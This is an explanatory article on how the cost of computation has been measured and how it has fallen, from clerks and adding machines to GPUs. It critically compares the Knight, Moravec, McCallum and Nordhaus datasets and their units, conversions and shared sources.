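# The cost of computation from mechanical calculators to GPUs

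## How the cost of a computation is measured across a century

The cost of computation is the price of a fixed amount of calculation. In the nineteenth century it was mostly a clerk's wage, and now it is mostly the cost of machines. Economists and computer scientists have tracked this cost from hand arithmetic through mechanical calculators and mainframes (the large central computers of the mid-twentieth century) to the graphics processing units, or GPUs, that run AI models. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007) found that the inflation-adjusted price fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. He knew of no other good or service with a comparable fall in price.

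Anyone who wants to check that figure or compare it with a later one has to decide how to define speed and price and how to state a rate of change. These choices affect the result, since the fall in cost is ten times as large when measured against wages instead of prices.

People did most calculation by hand until about 1900. In Nordhaus's sample, mechanical calculators last until 1945 and electromechanical ones run from 1902 to 1950. Computers built from relays (electrically operated switches) cover 1939 to 1944, vacuum-tube computers 1942 to 1961, and transistor computers 1956 to 1979. Microprocessors, which put a whole processor on one chip, begin in 1971. The chipmaker Nvidia sold the first chip under the name "GPU" in 1999 and in 2006 introduced CUDA, a platform that let programmers use GPUs for work other than graphics, according to *Hardware Trends Impacting Floating-Point Computations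 In Scientific Applications* (2024).

### Price-performance and its units

Price-performance is a machine's computing speed divided by its price. IBM's Blue Horizon supercomputer had a list price of $50 million in 2002 and performed 1,700 billion arithmetic operations per second, or about $30,000 for each billion operations per second. Nordhaus calculated that a 2004 Dell personal computer, though far slower, had 34 times the price-performance.

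Performance per dollar can be inverted to give the cost of a fixed amount of computation, which is a machine's hourly cost divided by the number of operations it performs in an hour. A machine that costs $1 an hour and performs a million operations per second performs 3.6 billion operations per dollar. Studies of GPUs tend to use the first form. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), for instance, divides speed by release price. Nordhaus's long series uses the second. The two measures move together as long as machines last equally long, run for similar hours and need similar amounts of operator time, which was not true of adding machines and computers.

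Speed is usually measured in one of two units. One is MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, which counts the basic operations a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers or moving a number from one place to another. A machine that completes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS. The measure is crude because it counts every instruction equally, even though division takes more work than addition and long numbers take more work than short ones. Nordhaus (2002), in *The Progress of Computing*, an earlier version of the same study, compared it to rating an engine by its revolutions per minute. A MIPS score therefore often means speed relative to a reference machine, the VAX-11/780 of the late 1970s, which is rated at exactly 1 MIPS. That machine was about 150 million times as fast as a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds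 and multiplies them in 80.

FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, is the usual unit of speed for scientific computers and GPUs. It counts arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Charts that compare chips often show a theoretical peak, the rate a chip would reach if all its arithmetic circuits stayed busy, and real programs generally run slower. The figure also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, each number has. A GPU can usually perform more operations per second on 16-bit numbers than on 64-bit ones, so *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports 16-, 32- and 64-bit performance separately. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that specialised hardware, including support for shorter numbers, raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten.

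There is no exact conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. Nordhaus equated a million FLOP/s with 2.5 MIPS in 2002, and his 2007 figures imply about 3.2. The choice of unit can also change the measured trend. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports an analysis by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in which MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOP/s per dollar every 7.7 years.

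### Comparing an adding machine with a GPU

A Burroughs adding machine of 1905 cost $359 and added up ledger columns as a clerk pressed the keys. An IBM 360/65 mainframe of 1965 cost $1.63 million and ran whatever programs its owner wrote. GPUs were first built to draw millions of pixels at once. *Recent progress and challenges in exploiting graphics processors in computational fluid dynamics* (2013) explains that this purpose favoured throughput, the total work done per second, over the speed of any single step. A central processor (CPU) does a few things at a time, each quickly. A GPU may have ten times the FLOP/s of a CPU and still help little with a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

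Nordhaus defined computer power as the number of times a machine can perform a given bundle of tasks in a given time. Ideally the bundle would weight each task by its economic importance, but almost no data exist on what people used their machines for in each decade. He instead used a chained index, a long series made by joining shorter ones that use different measures. He measured early machines by their addition speed and later ones by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for timing computers.

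Nordhaus argued that the changing bundle of tasks more likely hides some of the fall in cost than exaggerates it. If addition is the only task, the long-run result hardly changes, because computer power and addition speed grew at nearly the same pace. Nobody in 1900 could have bought a modern task, such as a car-crash simulation, at any realistic price, so the cost of such tasks has fallen by even more than the index shows. In his 2002 version, Nordhaus was less sure about the years after 1990, when different benchmarks gave different rates of improvement.

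There is also the matter of which object the price belongs to. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 processor sold for $218 and the Dell computer around it for $809. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, priced processors alone, and they warn that the result is not directly comparable with Nordhaus's series because chip prices and computer prices can diverge. Cost per operation also leaves out storage and the movement of data in and out, which the blog post *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* describes as most of the cost of some systems. (Hedonic price indexes, which estimate what each feature of a product is worth, try to handle this, and they come up again with the personal computer.)

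### Real prices and wages

A dollar bought much more in 1905 than in 1996. A real price corrects for this by dividing the original price by an index of general prices. Most of these studies use the index that covers everything the economy produces. In 1996 dollars, the $359 adding machine cost $5,630.

The alternative is to divide by wages, which gives the number of hours someone must work to pay for a calculation. Nordhaus saw two advantages in this. Labour and machines are both inputs to calculation, so an employer choosing between a clerk and a computer compares their prices. And a general price index already includes computers, so dividing by it removes a little of the fall being measured. Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of computation fell by a factor of 7.1 trillion in real prices and 73 trillion relative to wages. The second figure is about ten times larger because an hour's wages bought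 about ten times as much in 2006 as in 1850.

### From a purchase price to an hourly cost

A machine's owner gives up the interest that the money could have earned, and the machine loses value with age. Economists call the sum of the two the user cost, and Doms, Dunn and colleagues (2004), in *How Fast do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, describe it as the equivalent of a wage for capital. Nordhaus assumed real interest of 10 percent a year, depreciation of 10 percent a year and 2,000 hours of use, about 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. On a $10,000 machine the yearly charge is $2,000, or $1 an hour. (The text of his 2002 version gives depreciation as 20 percent, but the capital costs in its appendix work out to 20 percent for interest and depreciation together.)

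Operating costs must be added to the cost of the machine, and for old mechanical calculators they make up most of the total. At these rates the Burroughs adding machine cost 3.6 cents an hour. The 2002 appendix implies another 17 cents an hour in operating costs, close to the pay of a clerk earning eight dollars a week. For ENIAC, the electronic computer of 1946, the machine cost $48.70 an hour and operating it only about $2.40. Speed per dollar of purchase price therefore makes the adding machine look cheaper to use than it was, because it leaves out the operator's pay.

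Ten percent depreciation looks low for anything that improves quickly. Geske, Ramey and Shapiro (2004), in *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, write the yearly user cost as

price × (interest + depreciation − yearly price change of equivalent new machines)

When new machines get cheaper, the last term is negative, and subtracting it raises the cost. Nobody will pay full price for a two-year-old computer if a new one of the same power costs half as much. In their data on personal computers from the 1980s and 1990s, the price of an equivalent new machine fell by 32 percent a year, and used machines lost about 45 percent of their value per year of age. Doms and colleagues put the loss at roughly half. They separate the causes with an example in which a new PC always costs $1,000, each year's model is 25 percent better, and a one-year-old machine sells for $550. Of the 45 percent loss, 25 points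 come from the better new models and the other 20 from ageing, mostly because new software needs more than the old machine can provide.

With depreciation of 45 percent instead of 10, the $10,000 machine costs $2.75 an hour in its first year instead of $1. Nordhaus reasoned that errors of 10 or 20 percent hardly matter beside improvements of this size, but this error is much larger. It affects all fast-improving machines in much the same way, so it barely changes growth rates among postwar computers. It matters more where the series passes from adding machines, which kept their value because their successors were little better, to computers. There it overstates the total fall in cost, which is a factor of several trillion, by a factor of perhaps two or three.

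For GPUs, the hourly cost also depends on assumptions about use and depreciation. A chip in a data centre can run day and night, and spreading the $2,000 over all 8,760 hours of the year gives 23 cents an hour. Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) compares the six years over which companies depreciate GPUs with the three that sceptics propose, which is 17 or 33 percent of the original price each year. Old chips have recently continued to earn money, and Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* describes rental contracts into 2029 for A100 chips. Rental markets also give hourly prices directly, but advertised and transaction prices differ. For Nvidia's H100 chip in mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53.

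### Converting growth rates

Studies of computing state the same speed of progress in several ways, and the numbers look quite different. The easiest route between them is the logarithmic growth rate, the yearly change in the natural logarithm of a quantity. Call it g, written as a decimal:

- ordinary yearly growth = e^g − 1
- yearly fall in cost = 1 − e^(−g)
- doubling time in years = 0.693 ÷ g
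- years for a tenfold gain = 2.303 ÷ g

If price-performance rises tenfold in five years, its logarithmic growth rate g is the natural log of 10 (2.303) divided by 5, which is 0.46, or 46 percent a year. This is equivalent to ordinary growth of 58 percent a year, so price-performance doubles every 1.5 years and the cost of a computation falls by 37 percent a year.

| Logarithmic rate | Ordinary growth | Fall in cost | Doubling time | Tenfold gain |
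|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 3% | 23 years | 77 years |
| 23% | 26% | 21% | 3 years | 10 years |
| 46% | 58% | 37% | 1.5 years | 5 years |
| 59% | 80% | 44% | 1.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 69% | 100% | 50% | 1 year | 3.3 years |

The difference between the percentage fall in cost and the matching percentage rise in performance per dollar is negligible at 3 percent but large at 80 percent. If one study reports costs falling by 44 percent and another reports performance per dollar rising by 80 percent, a reader may think they disagree, though both describe the same change. Logarithmic rates avoid this confusion because they are the same size in both directions, so a doubling is plus 69 percent and a halving is minus 69 percent.

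The two versions of Nordhaus's paper report progress on different scales, which makes their estimates easy to misread. The 2002 version gives an ordinary average rate of 48 percent a year since 1940, and the 2007 version gives a logarithmic rate of 45 percent a year since 1945. On the logarithmic scale, the estimate rose from 39 percent to 45 percent, with a later starting year and more machines in the sample.

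### Reading a logarithmic chart

Researchers plot price-performance on a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by ten. Nordhaus's chart of the cost of computation covers 15 of these steps. On an ordinary scale, everything more than a decade or so before the end of the chart would lie along the bottom edge.

On a logarithmic scale, steady percentage growth makes a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A trend break, a date at which the growth rate changes, appears as a kink. A double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially, bends upward even on this scale. Its doubling time might be three years in one generation, a year and a half in the next and nine months in the one after. On a chart of cost, steady improvement slopes downward instead, and a double exponential bends downward.

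A nearly flat line that turns steep in the 1940s can be hard to tell from a smooth curve by eye, and scattered points may fit either. The logarithmic scale also makes errors look small. Estimates of the speed of early machines differ by as much as a factor of three, which is barely visible on a scale of 15 tenfold steps because it covers only half a step. If the estimate for one of two machines built ten years apart is off by that much, the logarithmic growth rate between them is off by 11 percentage points a year.

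## The datasets and how they depend on one another

Long-run charts of the cost of computing combine lists compiled by different people, because nobody has run the same test on every calculating device since 1850. Kenneth Knight of Stanford University made one such list in the 1960s. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made another in the 1980s and 1990s, and John McCallum put a third on the web. Most later authors copied, corrected or extended these lists, so two of their charts may have the same slope simply because they contain the same machines.

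### Knight's index

Knight's two articles in the trade magazine *Datamation*, published in 1966 and 1968, cover 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. For each computer, he gave the operations it performed per second and the seconds of machine time that a dollar of rent bought, without adjusting for inflation. Multiplying the two gives operations per dollar.

He did not time the machines. He calculated their speeds from their technical characteristics, once for scientific work and once for commercial work:

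P = 10^12 × M ÷ (t_c + t_io)

P is the number of operations per second. t_c is the time in microseconds that the processor needs for a million operations, and t_io is the time it stands idle during those operations, waiting for input or output. A machine that takes one microsecond per operation and never waits has a P of one million, multiplied by M, which is a factor for memory:

M = [(L − 7) × T × W ÷ (32,000 × 29)]^i

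L is the word length in bits, where a word is the group of digits that the machine handles at once. T is the number of words the memory holds, and W is 1 for machines with a fixed word length and 2 for those with a variable one. The divisor is the value for a memory of 32,000 words of 36 bits, so a machine with that memory has an M of 1. The exponent i is one half for scientific work and one third for commercial work. Cutting that memory to a quarter reduces the machine's scientific rating to 50 percent of its original value and its commercial rating to 63 percent.

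The processor time is a weighted sum:

t_c = 10^4 × (c1 × A + c2 × F + c3 × X + c4 × D + c5 × G)

A, F, X, D and G are the times in microseconds for a fixed-point addition (on whole numbers), a floating-point addition, a multiplication, a division and a logic instruction. The weights c1 to c5 are percentages, so the factor of 10^4 scales them to a million operations. For scientific work on a basic machine, the weights are 10, 10, 6, 2 and 72. Commercial programs consisted almost entirely of additions and logic. The idle time t_io depends on how much data goes in and out, how fast the tape or card equipment moves it, and how much of the transfer the machine can do while it calculates. For machines with magnetic tape, Knight assumed 20,000 words of input per million scientific operations and 100,000 per million commercial ones, and the same amounts of output.

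The weights came from real programs for more than 100 scientific problems on the IBM 704 and 7090, and from nine real business programs on the IBM 705. The memory factor has a weaker basis. Knight found no workable way to measure memory's contribution, so he asked 43 engineers, programmers and other knowledgeable people for their opinions and fitted the exponents to their answers.

Knight's work is hard to check now. Nordhaus wrote in 2002 that there appeared to be no trace of the underlying data. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalyses the published figures and reports finding no explanation of where the rental prices came from. It also tries to repeat Knight's test of Grosch's law, a 1960s rule that a computer's performance rises as the square of its cost. For commercial work in the 1950s and early 1960s it gets an exponent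 of 2.38, close to Knight's 2.18, but for scientific work it gets 3.56 where Knight had 1.92. With Knight's exponent for scientific work, twice the money buys almost four times the speed, and with the new one it buys about twelve times. Either Knight used different values from those he printed, or one of the two analyses contains a large mistake.

### Moravec's formula

Moravec needed a measure that would also work for people and adding machines. He defined computing power as the information a device produces per second, where information means surprise: an outcome that had one chance in 1,024 carries ten bits. As Nordhaus printed the formula in 2007,

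power = [6 + log2(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is the information in one operation, in bits. Picking a location in memory takes log2(memory) bits, and half the word length represents the number stored there. The constant 6 appears to cover the choice of instruction, since Moravec assumed 32 instructions and picking one of them takes five bits. The denominator is the average time per operation in seconds, with seven additions for every multiplication.

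Take the clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies them in 80. Nordhaus gave manual calculation a memory of 3.32 bits, which is one decimal digit. He did not state a word length, but five digits are 16.6 bits. Then

- information per operation = 6 + log2(3.32) + 16.6 ÷ 2 = 6 + 1.73 + 8.3 = 16.0 bits
- time per operation = (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8 = 16.1 seconds
- power = 16.0 ÷ 16.1 = 0.99

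This matches Nordhaus's scale, on which manual calculation equals one. A 32-bit word would raise the result to 1.47, but the clerk would then have to handle nine-digit numbers, which takes longer.

Nordhaus's 2002 version uses the whole word length in the formula instead of half, and multiplies the result by 0.05 to match modern benchmarks. The change in word length alters the ratio between a personal computer and a clerk by only about 15 percent. The 2002 version also has a slower clerk, who takes 10 seconds for an addition and two minutes for a multiplication. The 2007 clerk is about one and a half times as fast, which makes every later machine's advantage over the clerk a third smaller.

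Memory affects Knight's scientific rating much more than it affects Moravec's formula. Quadrupling the memory of a computer from the early 2000s would double Knight's rating, but it would add only two bits to roughly 53 in Moravec's formula, a gain of 4 percent.

Moravec published a first version of his data in the book *Mind Children* in 1988. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 machines from 1900 to 1997 and interpreted the rising curve as faster than exponential growth. The chart also appears in his *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), with a caption that describes it as the number of MIPS in $1,000 of computer but gives no price year. Nordhaus found little documentation behind the data and some inaccurate entries.

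### McCallum's table

McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003* lists more than 450 machines, from the Harvard Mark I to clusters of thousands of processors. It gives speeds in MIPS, scaled so that the VAX-11/780 is 1. Prices are in US dollars, not adjusted for inflation, and are missing from many rows.

Most rows before 1964 cite Knight's 1966 article, and their speeds are Knight's operations per second divided by a million. ENIAC, for example, has 18.2 operations per second in the Knight column and 0.0000182 MIPS in the performance column. McCallum thus counted one of Knight's composite operations as one instruction on the MIPS scale.

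Some of the early prices are multiples of the monthly rent rather than sale prices. The UNIVAC I rented for $25,000 a month, and its price is given as $900,000, exactly 36 times as much. The same multiple fits the UNIVAC II, the Honeywell 800 and the Burroughs 5000, among others. Other prices look similarly calculated, since the IBM 701 of 1953 and the Control Data 1604 of 1960 have the same price, $1,229,575. A fixed multiple doesn't distort comparisons between rented machines, but it can distort comparisons with the later minicomputers and personal computers, which have list prices. If 48 months' rent was nearer the true price, the prices of the rented machines are about a quarter too low.

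McCallum's table has a larger problem around 1972, where he changed his measure of speed. For IBM's 370/155 and 370/165 of 1971, he used Knight ratings, equivalent to 1.20 and 3.52 MIPS. For their 1973 successors, the 370/158 and 370/168, he used relative ratings from the trade press and arrived at 0.64 and 1.40 MIPS. By these figures, the new models were about half as fast as the old ones. Another column of the table gives speeds for all four machines from Edward Lias, who published figures for 237 systems in 1980 (The Shape of Code, *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s 60s 70s*, 2023). By Lias's figures, the new models were 51 and 21 percent faster. The change of measure therefore understates progress in these years by a factor of about three, at least for large IBM machines.

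For small machines the difference is reversed, and Lias's figures are higher than Knight's. Lias put the IBM 360/30 at 36,000 operations per second, against 11,650 on Knight's index. For the much larger 360/65, Lias's figure was 568,000 and Knight's was 1,061,000. The 360/65 was therefore about 16 times as fast as the 360/30 by Lias's figures and about 91 times as fast by Knight's. Knight's generous credit for memory probably explains part of this gap, because bigger models usually came with more memory.

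McCallum rated some supercomputers by LINPACK, a benchmark that measures a computer's speed in FLOP/s as it solves a system of linear equations. His figures work out to 7.1 MIPS per million FLOP/s for the Cray-1 of 1978, which was measured on a small set of equations. They work out to 0.79 for the giant machines after 1995, which were measured on very large sets, where such machines run much closer to full speed. MIPS in this table is itself a chained index.

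### Nordhaus's chain

Nordhaus began with Moravec's data, which he and his assistant Eric Weese set out to verify from original sources. His list grew from 187 devices in 2002 to 253 in 2007. For 1945 to 1961 he relied mainly on technical surveys by the US Army, with Knight's estimates as a second source up to 1966. McCallum supplied the performance data up to 2003, and Nordhaus evaluated the newest machines himself.

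For the years before 1940, he and Weese found performance data on 32 technologies, and he considered both the price and performance data reasonably reliable for 12 of them. Many of the early machines could not multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition. He assigned a memory of one word to machines that work by turning counters forward.

The chain joins four main kinds of measure. Up to about 1944 the measure is addition time, which Nordhaus converted into computer power with Moravec's formula. From the war to the early 1970s it is mostly Knight's index. MIPS ratings overlap with Knight's index and continue into the 1980s. The later measures are benchmarks, mainly Dhrystone (a short test program from 1984) and, from 1993, the suites of standard tests published by the organisation SPEC.

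Joining two measures requires a machine rated on both. The VAX-11/780 scores 1,657 on one version of Dhrystone and counts as 1 MIPS, so a personal computer that scores 165,700 is a 100-MIPS machine. Since the VAX also equals 150 million clerks, the personal computer equals 15 billion. A mistake at a join shifts all the machines before it relative to all the machines after it. It doesn't change the growth rate on either side, but it creates a false jump or pause between them, as with the two generations of IBM 370.

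Nordhaus worried that such mistakes might add up over a trillionfold increase, so he compared the two ends of the chain directly. His colleague Ray Fair ran a small program on a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. Nordhaus put the times into Moravec's formula and got 470 billion times the power of manual calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion for the same machine, and he concluded that the chaining had caused no obvious drift.

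However, the printed times do not produce his figure. They imply an average of 0.35 billionths of a second per operation. With a 32-bit word and 256 megabytes of memory, the formula gives about 150 billion, and the index is 2.7 times as large. This is still close for a chain that spans more than eleven orders of magnitude. But comparing only the two ends cannot reveal errors that cancel in between, so it offers little support for the dates at which growth sped up or slowed down.

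Nordhaus also compared the modern benchmarks with one another. He took 30 personal computers from the 11 months to November 1999 that had scores on both SYSmark98, a test of office programs, and WorldBench, a test by the magazine *PC World*. The two tests ranked the machines similarly, but performance per dollar improved by 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and 24 percent on WorldBench (both logarithmic rates), and he could not explain the difference. In a comparison of seven machines, the rates were 67 percent on SPEC and 66 percent on WorldBench. From 1992 to 2002, the rate was 52 percent a year on WorldBench and 62 percent on his own index. Over ten years that gap compounds to a factor of 2.7, about as large as the one in the Dell test.

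### The later series

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the best-known chart of this kind, which plots calculations per second per $1,000 over the twentieth century. His source list, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*, has 16 entries, most of them timelines and histories of computing. Two of the entries are Moravec's data file and *Mind Children*. The list does not match machines to sources. The list for a related chart, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, also names Moravec's file.

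Koh and Magee (2006) took most of their data on MIPS per dollar from Moravec and added some newer machines. Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber extended this series to 2014 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), using figures from four hardware websites, and adjusted it for inflation. Their post, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, says they did not rely on Kurzweil's later chart, which runs to 2010, because they could not find his data sources or tell whether he had corrected for inflation.

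Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) used McCallum's table in a report on brain emulation. They converted the prices to 2007 dollars and made two series, one in MIPS per dollar and one in LINPACK FLOP/s per dollar.

| Series | Machines | Speed | Price | Inflation | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 288, 1944–1967 | Own index | Rent | Dollars of the day | Technical data |
| Moravec | 150, 1900–1997 | MIPS, own formula | Machine | No price year in caption | Little documentation |
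| McCallum | Over 450, 1944 to early 2000s | MIPS | Purchase, or 36 months' rent | None | Knight, Lias, trade press, SPEC |
| Kurzweil | Twentieth century, later to 2010 | Calculations per second | $1,000 of computer | Unclear | Moravec, histories |
| Nordhaus | 253, 1850–2006 | Chained index | Hourly cost with operation | Consumer prices in 2001, GDP price index in 2007 | Knight, Moravec, McCallum, US Army, own research |
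| Koh and Magee, with Muehlhauser and Rieber | Moravec's list and additions, to 2014 | MIPS | Hardware | Adjusted | Moravec, hardware websites |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum's | MIPS and FLOP/s | McCallum's | 2007 dollars | McCallum |

### How much their agreement proves

AI Impacts compared how fast price-performance has grown in these series since the 1940s. In Nordhaus's 2001 draft and in Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, it rises tenfold about every 5 years (doubling every 1.5 years). In Sandberg and Bostrom's data, it rises tenfold every 5.6 years (doubling every 1.7 years) when performance is measured in MIPS, and every 7.7 years (doubling every 2.3 years) when it is measured in FLOP/s.

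The three figures for instructions are close, but Nordhaus's estimate varied about as much between versions of his paper. He put the time for a tenfold gain at 5.3 years in 2001, 5.8 in 2002 and 5.1 in 2007. The series also have overlapping sources. Nordhaus uses Moravec's list, as do Muehlhauser and Rieber, and he uses Knight and McCallum, as do Sandberg and Bostrom. The agreement between the series is good evidence that nobody miscopied the numbers or fitted the line wrongly. It is much weaker evidence that Knight's index was a fair measure of speed, because an error in the index would affect every series that uses it.

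Sandberg and Bostrom put the tenfold time for MIPS between 5.3 and 5.9 years by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from their own list and fitting each one again. The interval shows how much the result depends on which of McCallum's machines are in the sample. If his early speeds are all wrong in the same direction, the interval won't reveal it, because every sample contains the error.

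The FLOP/s figure looks like an independent check, but it disagrees with the others. AI Impacts preferred it to the four-year figure from a Wikipedia list, which has only two entries before 1990, on the grounds that Sandberg and Bostrom had hundreds of entries from that period. But in the 1944–2003 version of McCallum's table, only three machines before 1980 have both a price and a LINPACK speed: the Control Data 6600 of 1964, the IBM 370/158 of 1973 and the Cray-1. Unless Sandberg and Bostrom had other data, their FLOP/s trend provides very little evidence about the first decades of electronic computing.

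The long-run rate is still fairly reliable because the total change is so large. A tenfold gain every five years for sixty years is a factor of a trillion. Errors of a factor of three are common in these lists, but if the earliest speeds were wrong by that much, the tenfold time would be 4.8 or 5.2 years instead of 5.

Flaws in a shared source can greatly distort estimates of growth over a single decade. Nordhaus found slower growth in the 1970s, as did Sandberg and Bostrom, and AI Impacts noted how close their findings were. But both studies used McCallum's data, and McCallum changed his measure of speed in the early 1970s in a way that makes newer IBM machines look slow. The slowdown may still be real, but the agreement between the two studies adds little evidence for it because they share a source.

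Agreement between the datasets is stronger evidence for recent decades, because Muehlhauser and Rieber gathered their newest figures from hardware websites rather than from the older lists. AI Impacts found a tenfold gain every 3.5 to 4 years in each series it examined for the period after 1990, though the series cover different spans of years.

The series disagree about progress before 1940. Muehlhauser and Rieber's data, which derive from Moravec's for these years, show a tenfold gain about every 20 years. Moravec wrote of a thousandfold gain in speed over hand calculation between 1900 and 1940. Nordhaus, who went back to the original sources for the early machines, found no fall in cost in his 2001 draft. In 2007 he estimated that the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. The first relay computers, which appeared around 1940, may account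 for part of the difference. AI Impacts recommended that someone check Moravec's data because so many people reuse it. Nordhaus's research on the early machines comes closest to such a check, and it found little of the prewar progress that Moravec reported.

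## Clerks, adding machines and punched cards, 1850 to 1940

Before electronics, most of the cost of a calculation was wages. A clerk did the arithmetic on paper or with a machine that did part of it, and hardly any machine could complete a long calculation unattended. A faster machine therefore cut the cost only as far as it saved the clerk's time. Speed and cost could change at quite different rates, which matters for the dispute over how much progress there was before 1940.

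### Pencil and abacus

A clerk with a pencil adds a column digit by digit from the right and carries the tens. Nordhaus's clerk takes more than ten times as long to multiply as to add, because multiplying two five-digit numbers requires 25 single-digit multiplications and then adding five rows of results. Offices mostly needed addition, and people who could add long columns quickly, known as "lightning calculators", were in high demand. John Coleman, a president of the Burroughs company, said bookkeeping before the adding machine was "not an occupation for the flagging spirit or the wandering mind".

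An abacus holds a number as the positions of beads, with one rod for each decimal place. To add, the operator moves beads for each digit of the new number. The running total stays on the frame, so the operator writes nothing down until the end. Europeans used similar counting boards from Roman times until the Napoleonic era, then switched to arithmetic on paper. In Japan the abacus came into widespread use only in the nineteenth century, and examiners were still licensing operators in the 1950s.

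In 1946 a contest in Tokyo matched a champion abacus operator from the Japanese postal ministry against the US Army's most expert operator of an electric calculator in Japan. In the addition event, which used 50 numbers of three to six digits, the abacus champion took 75 seconds on average and the calculator operator took 120. They were about even at multiplication and division, and the abacus operator won four of the five events.

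Each side had one person, so the result depended as much on their skill as on their equipment. The champion spent 1.5 seconds on each number, which Nordhaus put at about four and a half times the power of manual calculation. He doubted that ordinary users came close. He estimated from the requirements of the Japanese licensing examinations that an operator with the lowest grade was only about 10 percent faster than a clerk with a pencil.

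### From the arithmometer to the adding machine

The first calculating machine to sell in large numbers was the arithmometer, which Thomas de Colmar patented in France in 1820. Its main buyers were insurance companies and scientists. The operator set a number with levers and turned a crank, and each turn added the number to a total on a row of dials. To multiply by 346, the operator turned the crank six times, moved the dials along one place, turned it four times, moved them again and turned it three times, which took 13 turns instead of 346. But setting the levers was slow, and Nordhaus gave up on a version of the machine after an hour without completing one addition.

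Frank Baldwin in the United States and W. T. Odhner in Russia built more compact circular machines between 1872 and 1874. The original Odhner cost $196. According to Nordhaus's 2002 appendix, it took about 17 seconds to add, slightly longer than a clerk with a pencil. It was faster at multiplication, taking 50 seconds compared with the clerk's two minutes.

The machines that suited ledgers had keys. Dorr Felt designed one in 1884 and William Burroughs another in 1885, both with a column of keys for each decimal place. To enter $42.50, a clerk pressed one key in each of three columns and none in the last. Each keystroke on Felt's Comptometer immediately added its digit to the total, while the keys on Burroughs's machine only set the number, which the clerk then printed and added by pulling a handle. *The Burroughs Adding and Listing-Machine* (Engineering, 1907) describes the machine printing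 a column of pounds, shillings and pence and then, almost automatically, the total underneath. Banks and clearing houses used it widely because they needed the printed list as well as the sum.

Burroughs and three partners founded the American Arithmometer Company in 1886, according to The Henry Ford's *Advertisement for the Burroughs Adding Machine Class 1, 1901-1907*. Their first fifty machines failed. *Work On Some Of The Present Day Models* describes the remedy, a "dash pot", which was a small cylinder of oil with a plunger that absorbed shocks and kept the mechanism at one speed however the operator treated it. The company made its first hundred saleable machines in 1891. By the 1900s it had several competitors. Office Museum lists two, Dalton and Standard, whose machines had ten keys instead of a full bank.

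Nordhaus estimated that manufacturers had made about 110 calculating devices by 1850, 690 by 1880, 8,200 by 1900, 130,000 by 1910 and 910,000 by 1920, not counting abacuses and counting boards. The early counts are rough. He also cites records of 500 arithmometers by 1865, more than his total of 330 for all devices by 1870. Either way, nearly all the growth came after 1900. He estimated that in 1900 the calculating machines in use supplied about a thousandth of one clerk's computing power for each hour that Americans worked. By the middle of the century they supplied about one clerk's worth.

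In a 1909 promotional book called *A Better Day's Work*, the Burroughs company compared how long a clerk would take to list and add 36 amounts with and without its adding machine. The amounts ranged from 74 cents to $1,456,789.34. Burroughs estimated that a diligent clerk paid eight dollars a week would take nine minutes by hand, or 15 seconds per amount. With the machine, he would take a minute and a half, or 2.5 seconds per amount.

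This was more an advertisement than an experiment, since the company chose the column and did not say how many clerks it had timed. The clerk also had to write down every amount, while the machine printed it. The machine's advantage was smaller if the amounts were already in a ledger and the office wanted only the total. Nordhaus's 2007 paper gives a clerk's addition time as seven seconds, and his 2002 appendix gives 3.3 seconds for the Burroughs Model 9, which makes the machine about twice as fast.

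The Burroughs column and the Tokyo addition test contained roughly the same number of digits, so their times can be compared. The Burroughs machine took 90 seconds in 1909, and the electric calculator took 120 seconds in 1946. The operators were different, and Burroughs had an incentive to show its machine at its best. Still, these times give no sign that nearly forty years of engineering had made keyboard addition faster. The operator still had to read each number and press the keys.

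### Hollerith's punched cards

Herman Hollerith, whose company later became part of IBM, designed a system in the late 1880s that let clerks enter data once and count them many times. Its first big job was the US census of 1890. A clerk punched each person's answers into a card with 288 possible hole positions. An operator then placed the card in the tabulator and pressed a grid of metal pins onto it. Wherever there was a hole, a pin went through and closed an electrical circuit, which moved a counter forward by one. Another signal opened one box in a sorter, and the operator put the card there for the next count. Sometimes a scrap of card stayed attached at the edge of a hole, and the machine misread the card.

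In an 1889 government test, the tabulator took five and a half hours (5 hours 28 minutes in Nordhaus's 2001 draft) to count 10,491 cards, or 1.9 seconds each. That rate excludes the time clerks spent punching the cards. Nordhaus calls the machine far faster than any other method of counting but gives no time for clerks counting the same records by hand, so the test does not show how much faster it was than hand counting. The tabulator could only count, not subtract, multiply or divide.

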